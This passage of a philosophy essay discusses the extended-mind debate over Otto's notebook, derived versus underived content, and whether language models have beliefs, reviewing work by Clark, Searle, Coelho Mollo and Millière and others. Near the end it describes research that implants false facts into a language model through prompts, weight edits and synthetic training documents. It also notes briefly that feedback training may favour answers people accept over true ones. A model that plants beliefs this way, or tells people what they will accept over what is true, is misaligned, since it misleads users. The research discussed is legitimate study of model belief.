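Clark admits that a notebook entry doesn't change while Otto isn't using it. Memories do, because people reconstruct what they remember, and their moods, goals and later learning can affect the result. Popple (2026) argues in *The Write Kind of Memory* that Otto's and Inga's cases are therefore not functionally alike. She accepts that a state's causal role determines whether it is mental, but she thinks memory regulates what a person believes as well as storing it.

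Clark replies that what matters is the role information plays once a person retrieves it. Suppose Otto sees a car accident and writes down the colour of the car. An experimenter might have given him a false memory of the colour, but can't change the written entry that way. Whichever colour Otto retrieves, though, will guide his answers and further beliefs in the same way. Clark adds that for many years scientists widely thought of human memory as a store of fixed text. This picture was inaccurate, but nobody thought it implied that people had no minds.

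He also thinks we would count learning a text by rote as a kind of knowledge, even if the text is in Latin and the learner doesn't understand it. But, as with Levy's songs, a person can remember the words without believing them.

The historical point is better. If we had discovered that Inga's memories never changed in storage, we would still say she had beliefs. So staying the same doesn't prevent the notebook's entries from being beliefs.

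But a standing belief can also affect its owner when she isn't trying to recall it, and here Inga and Otto differ. Suppose the museum has moved to 54th Street and Inga sees it there while walking past. She is surprised, though she wasn't thinking about its address. Otto walks along the same street with his notebook in his pocket and isn't surprised. He may even write down the new address without noticing that he wrote 53rd Street on an earlier page. The next time he wants to go, he will trust whichever entry he finds.

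Inga's memory can also come to mind at useful moments. If her bus turns into 53rd Street, she may remember that the museum is there and decide to get off. Otto's entry won't remind him of anything unless he happens to open the notebook.

Clark could reply that Inga's memory sometimes fails too. People overlook conflicts between their beliefs, and they often remember something only after it would have been useful. But Inga's memory usually works, whereas a closed notebook never reacts to what Otto sees. Clark claims that information guides behaviour in the same way once someone retrieves it, but much of a memory's value depends on when it comes to mind. This difference is serious for a functionalist, who judges whether an entry is a belief entirely by what it does.

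Perhaps the entries in Otto's notebook can be beliefs even though he has to consult them deliberately. A woman whose memory worked only when she deliberately asked herself a question would miss many connections that other people make, but we might still say that she knows her own address. She differs from Otto in several other ways, though, and it isn't obvious that we can ignore them all.

### Does common-sense functionalism support Clark?

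Wadham argues that Clark overlooks this possibility in his main argument. Clark relies on common-sense functionalism, the view that something is a belief if it has the causal role we ordinarily take beliefs to have. He challenges his opponents to find a difference between Inga and Otto that matters by this standard. Each time they propose one, he imagines a Martian or an unusual human who differs from us in that way and still seems to have beliefs. For instance, one of his Martians has no recency effect, and another stores images of text.

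These cases show at most that no single feature is necessary for belief. Wadham points out that some combination of the features may still be necessary. He compares Clark to someone who holds up a drumstick and insists that it is a pen. Told that it can't write, the person replies that a pen that has run out of ink is still a pen, and told that it doesn't look like a pen, he replies that a pen can have an unusual shape. He can answer every objection in this way even though the drumstick isn't a pen.

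Clark takes his functionalism from Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell, who use pens to explain their view. They say that a pen may lack any one of the usual features so long as it has enough of the others. Wadham applies this to belief. Beliefs typically guide action, but a determined deceiver might have beliefs and never act on them. Beliefs also typically respond to evidence, and people usually can't choose what to believe. Something unusual in one of these respects may still be a belief, but something unusual in nearly all of them probably isn't. Cases in between may have no clear answer.

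Fodor makes a similar complaint in the London Review of Books. He says someone can get from being poor to being rich by small steps, but it doesn't follow that poor people are rich.

Wadham makes the same criticism of Mark Sprevak's argument against Clark. Sprevak applies Clark's method to the conditions that are supposed to keep ordinary books and other absurd candidates out of the mind. He imagines one Martian whose memories are often unavailable, another who quickly checks whether each memory is plausible, and a third whose memories are hard to reach. All three still seem to have beliefs. If so, Sprevak argues, Clark can't use constant availability, automatic endorsement or easy access to exclude anything, and functionalism leads to absurd results.

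Clark could answer that his conditions matter in combination, even if none of them is necessary. But then his critics can also say that the differences between Otto and Inga matter in combination. Wadham thinks Clark must either explain why his critics face a stricter rule than he does or find another argument.

This is a good objection to Clark's method, and it doesn't depend on any particular view of content. It doesn't show that Otto's entry isn't a belief. To decide that, we have to consider all the differences together:

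- Otto can't use the entry when he can't see.
- It doesn't surprise him when he meets evidence against it.
- It doesn't come to mind when something related to it happens.
- It doesn't change when he learns something that conflicts with it, unless he finds it and corrects it.

However, the entry explains where Otto goes, he trusts it, and he can reason from it once he has read it. He can also tell other people what is written in it. In these respects it is much more like a belief than a guidebook is. Common-sense functionalism seems to count it as an in-between case.

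Clark and Chalmers could fall back on their proposal to widen the ordinary notion of belief. But the wider notion would support fewer predictions. If someone says that Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street, we can predict that she will be surprised to find it on 54th Street, but we can't predict this of Otto. So even as a recommendation, their proposal has a drawback that they would need to weigh against its simplicity.

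### When the record writes itself

A paper notebook changes only when somebody writes in it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) observes that the early examples of extended minds mostly involved memory, where it matters that the outside resource stays fixed. Generative AI is different because it produces new material. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that Clark and Chalmers's view can cover AI systems as well as notebooks.

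Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an AI assistant that can see through a camera on his glasses. When he passes the museum on 54th Street, the assistant tells him that his notes place the museum on 53rd Street and offers to correct them. When his bus turns into a street he has made notes about, the assistant reminds him of them. Because it acts without being asked, this assistant would remove several of the differences on the list and do more of what a memory does than a notebook can.

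But it may also store things that Otto has never accepted. Consider three entries:

- A friend tells Otto the address, and the assistant overhears and records it.
- The assistant finds the address of a gallery on a website and saves it, though Otto has never heard of the gallery.
- While Otto is asleep, the assistant reads that the museum has moved and changes "53rd" to "54th" in his notes.

The overheard address is much like an entry in the old notebook, since Otto accepted it when his friend told him, although he didn't write it down. The gallery's address is harder to count as his belief. If Otto would accept it on reading it, it meets every condition except past endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers were unsure about. Without that condition, Otto could acquire thousands of beliefs in a second if his assistant downloaded a city directory. If Otto and Twin Otto differ in belief because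 of what is written in their notebooks, the altered note would change Otto's belief about the museum overnight, which is also strange, since he wouldn't have learned anything.

We could avoid these results by requiring that a person has at some point endorsed everything they believe. But if someone secretly implanted a memory in Inga's brain, it might become one of her beliefs even though she had never endorsed it.

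We can exclude the unread entry on less demanding grounds. Inga's implanted memory would affect what surprises her and what she infers, and it could come to mind when something reminded her of it. The unread address does none of this for Otto. He is ready to form a belief about the gallery when he reads the address, but he doesn't have one yet. So a statement that a person has never read or accepted is not plausibly one of her beliefs if it merely sits in a device until she asks for it. The case for calling it a belief would be much better if the device made it affect her thinking as widely as an implanted memory would, even if she had no part in putting it there.

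Once Otto has read and accepted the gallery's address, the entry has the same status as one he wrote himself. It makes no obvious difference that a machine chose the words, just as it would make none if a friend had written the entry.

### Trusting a record that others can change

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that AI output generally fails another of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, automatic endorsement. Otto automatically accepts what he reads in his notebook, but people shouldn't do the same with a large language model's output. The paper concludes that a model used well is "consulted, not extended". It favors José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's concept of "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic endorsement.

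This shows that a careful user of such a model doesn't meet the condition. But the condition concerns what people do, not what they should do, and the same paper describes automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. A careless user could therefore meet the condition when a careful user doesn't. This is odd but not absurd, because gullible people have beliefs too. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) uses Otto's case to introduce an account of delusions distributed between a person and an AI system.

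Kim Sterelny raised a related worry about notebooks long before there were AI assistants. As Clark reports it, other people can reach records kept outside the head, so those who use them have to guard against sabotage and deception. The parts of a body have evolved to cooperate and don't need to check one another's signals so carefully. Clark agrees that the danger is real but denies that people treat everything they perceive with such caution. Magicians depend on this lack of caution, and in experiments people often fail to notice large changes in a film while attending to something else.

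In an experiment mentioned in *New Scientist*, researchers secretly added a word to a typed list. Someone who relied on such a list couldn't tell the added word from the others by looking. An assistant that edits its own notes could put Otto in this position every day. If he trusts it completely, he meets the condition of automatic endorsement, but he can't tell which entries came from him. The condition of past endorsement would still distinguish his entries from the others, but only someone with a record of the changes could apply it.

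Many assistants also don't show their users the stored record. In a system that uses retrieval, a language model looks up passages in a store and writes an answer based on them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes have argued that such systems have something in common with extended minds. But in these systems, what is in the store can differ from what the user accepts. Suppose the stored note says that the museum is on 53rd Street until May, and in June the assistant tells Otto that it is on 53rd Street. He accepts the answer and walks there. The note is accurate and helped cause his walk to 53rd Street, but what he now believes isn't what is written in it.

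## Does anything in an AI system have content not borrowed from people?

When Otto's AI assistant saves an address, it stores an English sentence, which has derived content just as the ink in his notebook does. But the working states of the program that runs the assistant might get their content, if they have any, in some other way. Many philosophers think they can't. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment about a man in a locked room.

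### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. He has rules in English for matching characters with other characters by shape. People outside pass in more characters, which are in fact questions, and he follows the rules to pass back characters that are good answers. He seems to them to know Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he compares the characters to a database and the rule book to a program.

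Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself to give a system intentionality. The characters in the Chinese room have content only because people can read them. If the same is true of a computer's symbols, their content comes from programmers and users, so it is derived.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the characters, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Clark's point about parts and wholes supports this reply. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This shows that moving the system into his head doesn't help the man understand Chinese, but the disagreement was about whether the system understands it.

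Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out underived content in machines. Searle holds that a device would need causal powers equal to the brain's to have it, and that designing a program isn't enough to supply them. Someone who explains content by causal relations and history can agree that the program alone isn't enough. On Dretske's theory, for example, two computers could run the same program and differ in content because only one acquired its states through learning.

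### From the encyclopedia to the chess computer

In the essay with the vending machine, Dennett describes how people extend the idea of derived content to more and more capable machines. An encyclopedia has content only because people made it to hold information and use it for that. Suppose engineers put its text into a computer and turn its index into a system that answers typed questions. The device would still be a tool for looking things up, even if a naive user thought she was talking to someone. A chess computer has the further goal of beating its opponent, and some of its states stand for positions on the board. But its makers gave it that goal, so it too seems to have only derived content.

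Dennett sets out this series to question it. He calls it persuasive but "not really an argument", then describes the robot that guards its sleeping builder. The series also fails to distinguish between giving a machine its overall purpose and deciding what each of its states stands for. The programmer of an ordinary chess computer does both, since she decides, for instance, which number in its memory will stand for a knight. Engineers who train a large language model, a neural network that learns from text to predict the next piece of text, give the model a purpose but leave training to form most of its internal states.

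Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks that language models have only derived intentionality. He compares them with a thermometer that displays 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. He argues that language models capture statistical relations among pieces of text without any access to what the text is about. But a thermometer doesn't learn, so the comparison can't show whether learning from text could connect a model's states with the world.

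### Text and the states that produce it

Suppose someone asks a model where the Museum of Modern Art is, and it outputs the sentence "The museum is on 53rd Street." To produce this output, the model turns the question into lists of numbers, called vectors, and transforms them in many layers of calculation. Its internal states include these vectors and its weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted and that govern the calculations.

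A model's outputs could have borrowed meaning while some of its internal states have underived content. Similarly, when Inga tells someone the address, her sentence has its content by convention, but critics of the Otto's notebook example say that her memory of the address does not. Much of the recent debate is about outputs, and some philosophers deny that outputs have even borrowed meaning.

### Does text need an intention behind it?

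In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that text means something only if whatever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" means here, even though her audience has good reason to understand it differently.

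The argument is meant to cover unambiguous words too. The same marks could mean different things in different possible languages, so something has to connect them with the conventions of one language. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and which of these Sita is speaking depends on her attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, so she doesn't have to think about conventions. It is enough, for example, that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

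Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even these. A model splits text into tokens, often fragments of words, gives each one a number, and learns to predict tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they say it cannot encode what kind of data its vectors come from. Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita would recall where the two places are and which train connects them, whereas a model would calculate which tokens were likely to come next. They think the model's answer seems meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning, and they accept that people can learn from text that has only this.

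One of their reasons is that a model has a single vector for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about. But Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the networks behind current models begin with one vector for each word and then replace it with another that depends on the surrounding words. If a user asks which mammals can fly, the later vectors for "bat" in the answer can reflect the question. This doesn't show that the model intends anything, but it removes one reason for thinking that its states couldn't distinguish the two meanings. The point about proteins isn't decisive either, because neurons also handle similar kinds of signals from very different sources, and it doesn't follow that neurons represent nothing.

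### Words with a history

Another approach is to ask where the words come from. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, contrast two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants form one by chance as they cross some sand. The other is a text message from Luke, who has read the claim in a short article and knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

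Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model that learned from the same article as Luke would also have received more than strings of symbols, since the words in its training text have a history of referring to things. If the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too. They argue only that the model's isolation from the world isn't a good reason to deny that it belongs, and don't claim to have shown that it does.

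They also imagine Izzy, who spends his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a screen. They suggest that most people would accept that Izzy could refer to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reference requires perceiving the thing or someone connected with it. But Izzy is human, and people may accept that his words refer because they assume he has thoughts and intentions behind them. His case therefore doesn't show that a system without thoughts and intentions could refer.

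Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this point with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor when he uses it, even though he got the name from people who were. Kripke concluded that a name keeps its reference only if the person who picks it up intends to use it for the same thing. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention may be necessary, but they think it could be simple enough for a child to have, and they leave open whether models can have it.

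Whichever side is right, the content at issue is borrowed. If the model's word refers to Peano through the history of human use, it refers the same way a name in a library book does, and critics of Otto's notebook would call that content derived.

Grindrod argues that language models use words meaningfully, even if they fail to satisfy theories of mental content. He applies theories of linguistic meaning instead, including Millikan's, and notes that using a language depends on a system of language that already exists. On Millikan's theory, Otto's entry "The museum is on 53rd Street" has content because sentences of that form have a history of helping speakers and hearers. A model that has learned the pattern from human text plausibly continues this history, whether or not it intends anything.

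Grindrod wants to show that models can use words meaningfully in a sense that isn't derivative, by which he means that the content needn't come from any mental state of the model or its users on the occasion of use. This content is still conventional, so it isn't the kind that critics say Inga's memory has.

### Copies and newly coined names

Most of a model's sentences aren't copies of anything in its training text, which makes it harder to see how they inherit meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) examines the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy is about Shakespeare because it is causally connected to what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.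 Text has "basic" meaning, in their terms, only if someone with beliefs, desires and intentions produced it directly. The biographer's manuscript therefore has basic meaning, even though its content is derived in the sense that matters for Otto's notebook.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names, to show that new sentences can have derivative meaning. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words inherit their meanings from earlier uses, and the program preserves the structure that combines them. Lederman and Mahowald think that modern models similarly preserve a more general feature, intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. A program that picked individual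 words at random might produce a sentence about Shakespeare by accident, but they judge that the string as a whole would mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that go with intelligibility. Suppose people spoke a language whose sentences had the same forms and frequencies as those of English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on their writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This is a fair objection to the claim that a model detects meaning as such. But it doesn't show that the model's words have no meaning, since the women on Earth and Twin Earth may be alike inside even though their words for water refer to different liquids.

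A name that no one has used before is a harder case for the comparison with libraries. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person and give true facts about them under an invented name, so that they could guess who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played an important part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name didn't inherit its reference from the training text.

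The reference might come from someone's intentions instead, and they consider four possibilities:

- **People who rated the model's answers in training.** But models without this training can probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **The model's creators.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if two teams built the same model for different purposes, it would be odd if only one team's model could refer to Robespierre.
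- **The user who asked the question.** But the name would seem to refer to him even if a random process had happened to produce the request.
- **The reader.** This view, which they find the most promising, has to explain why a sentence from a model means something when the same sentence blown into the sand by the wind doesn't.

The name "Marion Starlight" might also get its reference from the text itself, by referring to whoever fits the description, which consists of ordinary words with inherited meanings. This would explain the example if the description fitted only Robespierre, but Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the same reaction. If the name definitely refers to Robespierre, the difference may lie in the model, for instance in a state that would lead it to accept one guess and reject the other. The case against purely borrowed content therefore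 depends on what is inside the model. Lederman and Mahowald go further and count such cases as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

### Training as a source of functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's internal states can be about things in the world independently of how people interpret them. Drawing on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, they require that such a state carry information about the thing, and that selection or learning have given it the function of carrying that information.

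Coelho Mollo and Millière think text alone can provide enough information about the world. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so patterns in their writing reflect patterns in the world. In one experiment they cite, researchers did better than chance at predicting the coordinates of cities from the internal states of several language models. In another, researchers gave a model a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes, and it then produced good codes for colour words that weren't among the examples. They accept that a match in structure between a model's internal states and the world isn't enough to give those states content, since it is easy to find such a match between almost any two sets of things.

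The model is connected to the city through other people, but many human thoughts are connected to their objects in the same way. Most people have never come across enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish depending on people in this way from depending on how people interpret something. Aizawa needs the same distinction to explain how Inga's memory can have underived content even though she learned the address by reading it.

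They also don't think that a camera would make the decisive difference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do over their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but it would still have only data about the world. This argument counts against Keshet, who holds that a system's meanings can't be its own unless it interacts with the world through its senses or experience. But they accept that sensory data would carry more information about the world than text does.

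The condition about functions is harder to meet. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with the actual text and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, some of the network's states exist partly because they helped it predict. This resembles the history of the pigeon's brain state C, which on Dretske's theory came to represent a red light through training.

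Someone might object that engineers choose the text and decide what counts as an error, so any resulting functions are borrowed from them. But the pigeon's trainer also had an aim and decided when the bird would get food, and on Dretske's theory this doesn't make the content of C depend on her interpretation. Similarly, a breeder may select dogs for herding without deciding which state of a dog's brain will represent a sheep. The state of Dennett's vending machine, however, is about quarters only because its owners use it to detect quarters. A designer's aim makes content derived when it settles what a state stands for, which is different from setting up a learning process that then settles this.

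The pigeon needs food, whatever its trainer thinks, whereas the network doesn't need its errors to be small. Philosophers who believe functions depend on the needs of a living thing can therefore accept that the pigeon's state has underived content and deny that the network's does. Those who think a function depends only on why a state developed and persisted don't have this reason to treat the two differently.

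### Predicting text and succeeding at tasks

Even if training creates functions, they may have nothing to do with museums or cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from "ultimate" functions it performs by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. The proximate function provides a standard only for matching text. Suppose the museum had moved years ago, but nearly every page in the training data still gave its old address. Predicting the new address would usually count as an error, even though it would be correct. Next-word training therefore favours states that track what people write, and these track the museum only to the extent that people write the truth about it.

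Games are a possible exception. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière report growing evidence that it nevertheless developed states that represent the position on the board and help it predict legal moves. The text can hardly differ from the facts in this case, because the moves determine the position. Training on prediction alone could therefore give the network's states the function of tracking the position. A sequence of sentences about a museum, by contrast, doesn't determine where the museum is.

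For ordinary subjects, Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on later training with human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. The model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Because the rankers are told to favour truthful answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of making true statements. If it then gives the wrong street for the museum, it has failed by a standard that concerns the museum itself.

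Rewarding a model's answers improves on next-word training, but people can reward an answer only for seeming true to them. If most of them wrongly thought that the museum was on 54th Street, training would favour that answer. So the process might give the model the function of saying what people will accept as true, rather than what is true. A similar problem arises over whether the signal in a frog's eye means a fly or just something small and dark. The problem is more serious for the model because the standard depends on people's beliefs, and content that depended on those beliefs might be borrowed.

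Training on tasks with a checkable result avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a model has to repair a computer program, and software tests the repair by running the program. People choose the task and write the tests, but they don't have to judge the result. If a state that tracks whether a certain file exists helps the model succeed, further training may strengthen it for that reason. The state's past success would then have depended on the file, not on anyone's opinion of it. This is closer to the pigeon's case than prediction or human feedback is, and such states are the best candidates for underived content on a theory like Dretske's. This applies only to states that the tasks have shaped, which may be a small part of what the model learned from text.

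Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can temporarily acquire functions from examples in a user's request. A few colour words paired with their codes might set a standard for the next answer, even though the model's weights don't change. This is a weaker candidate for underived content, because the standard comes from what the user's words mean, and the supposed function ends with the exchange.

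Their proposal remains controversial. Grindrod doesn't find it plausible that models are sources of mental intentionality. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that a connection with things in the world is the only kind of grounding relevant to this problem, but maintains that it is still unsolved.

### Did anyone give the states their meanings?

Adams and Aizawa's argument about yellow flags and brain states suggests a test. People can agree on a meaning only for something they can pick out, so a state that nobody has picked out doesn't have its content by agreement.

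The learned states of a network seem to pass this test. Engineers assign numbers to tokens, and the words in the training text have conventional meanings, but nobody agreed that a certain pattern in the later layers would stand for a city's location or for a black disc on an Othello board. Researchers have to find out by experiment what such patterns represent, and they can be wrong. With an ordinary chess program, they could ask the programmer which number stands for a knight. So if the learned states have content, it isn't conventional in the way the content of Otto's entry is. This is an inference from what Adams and Aizawa say about brains, and they don't apply it to networks themselves.

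They could object that these states wouldn't exist without human language. But they answered a similar objection about mental images of cars by calling the dependence merely historical. If that answer is good for a person who has learned about Euler circles, it can also be given for a network that has learned from English text.

The test can rule out agreement as the source of a state's content, but passing it doesn't establish that the state has any content. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the pattern of cracks in a rock, for example, and the cracks don't mean anything. Showing that a state has content also requires a theory of content and evidence that the state satisfies it.

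### States that people can edit

Networks are also much easier to inspect than brains. Researchers can record the activity of every unit. They can also strengthen a pattern that seems to go with a topic and see whether the model writes about it more often, or alter weights so that the model gives a different address for the museum. Adams and Aizawa concede that if people had this kind of access to brain states, they might sometimes be able to control the content of thoughts by convention. So their reason for denying that brain states have conventional content doesn't apply unchanged to networks.

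But access only makes an agreement possible. Suppose researchers label a pattern "museum" and then find that strengthening it makes the model write about penguins. They would conclude that the label was wrong, whereas a community that adopts a yellow flag for surrender can't be wrong about what the flag means. When researchers edit a pattern, they usually rely on what it already does in the network. In this respect, changing the address a model gives is more like implanting a false memory in Inga than writing a new line in Otto's notebook, because the change works without anyone, including the model, reading it as a sentence.

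Editing can also introduce derived content. An engineer might add a unit to a network, decide that it will stand for the user's being a child, and connect it so that the model uses simpler words when the unit is active. Like a petrol gauge, the unit would get its content from its designer's decision. If later training kept the unit because it helped the model succeed with children, the unit might also acquire a learned function. Its content would then have two sources, which could give it different contents. For example, training might adapt the unit to respond to anyone who writes in short sentences, while the engineer's label stayed the same.

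## Could an AI system have beliefs of its own?

Suppose training has given one of a language model's internal states the underived content that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. The state still might not be a belief, because a wish, a guess or a supposition can have the same content. A model writing a story may also have to represent the museum as being somewhere else. To be a belief, a state also has to guide inference and action as beliefs do.

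*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes a similar point about efforts to read the internal states of AI systems. If researchers detect that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" program that would list a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

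Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would hold its standing beliefs and its patterns of activity the occurrent ones. On this view, if a model has a belief about the museum's address, that belief is in the weights until a question makes it active.

### Four standards for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for finding beliefs in a language model. They look for something inside the model that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model outputs, because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows to see which they think is more likely, but a model can't collect the dollar and may have no use for it. Researchers instead use a probe, a small separate program that takes some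 of the numbers inside the model while the model processes a sentence and estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true.

They hold that the probe's readings should mostly be right on questions whose answers the model ought to know, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Otherwise, true beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy on one set of sentences can mislead. The computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences like "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

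Coherence means that the marks fit together. If a model marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model shouldn't mark both as true. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, because a probe might be detecting the opinions of most Westerners, which are also fairly coherent.

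The third standard, uniformity, requires the same representation of truth to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. There is some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities could change when the statements contained the word "not".

Finally, the model must use the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal state so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it relied on that state.

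A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence and use are part of any functionalist account of belief, but accuracy and uniformity are included partly because they help researchers, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. They prefer accuracy to reasonableness because it is easier to test, though a model trained on bad evidence might have reasonable beliefs that are mostly false. If Inga's brain stored addresses in one way and sums in another, we would still say she had beliefs about both. So a model that fails the uniformity standard may still have beliefs that are hard to read.

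Herrmann and Levinstein also set aside questions about reference and how symbols connect with the world. A state could therefore meet all four standards whether its content is derived or underived.

### One degree of belief, sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested coherence and use by examining models' responses. They asked whether a single degree of belief could predict how a model would respond to many different prompts about the same case. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

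Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to estimate how likely something was, and in the other 13 it had to make a decision. Some of the decisions were equivalent but worded differently. For example, in one prompt the rule was to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the model could take a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point if not. If *p* is the chance of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 20 percent. So anyone who wants the best average result should make the same choice in all three versions.

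Smolin and Wilder gave each case a number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and assumed that the chance of a "yes" to each decision depended on *z* in this way:

logit(chance of "yes") = α + β × logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)) and β > 0

α and β could differ between prompts, but not between patients. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict the rest.

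For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models did much worse. Giving each case two numbers instead of one made almost no difference. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

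These results are good evidence that capable models' answers fit together and that something like a degree of belief guides their decisions. But a simple risk calculator could also produce one number from a patient's profile and compare it with a threshold, and nobody would say that the calculator believed the patient was ill. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate for wordings and subjects that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit their equations, which is more impressive because a calculator for kidney disease can't handle an unrelated task such as playing Werewolf.

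But each prompt repeated the patient's profile, so the model could work out its answer afresh every time. The experiment therefore shows that a model is disposed to reach similar judgements from the same evidence, which is different from having a stored belief like Inga's. It also doesn't settle where the content comes from. Smolin and Wilder can treat *z* as a belief about kidney disease because they know what the prompts and answers mean in English. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

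### How firmly do models hold implanted facts?

Researchers can study stored beliefs by giving a model a new one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 computer-generated documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

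They then tested whether the false fact affected answers to questions that didn't mention it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. The prompt and the training documents both usually led to answers that fitted the false fact, but direct editing mostly failed to.

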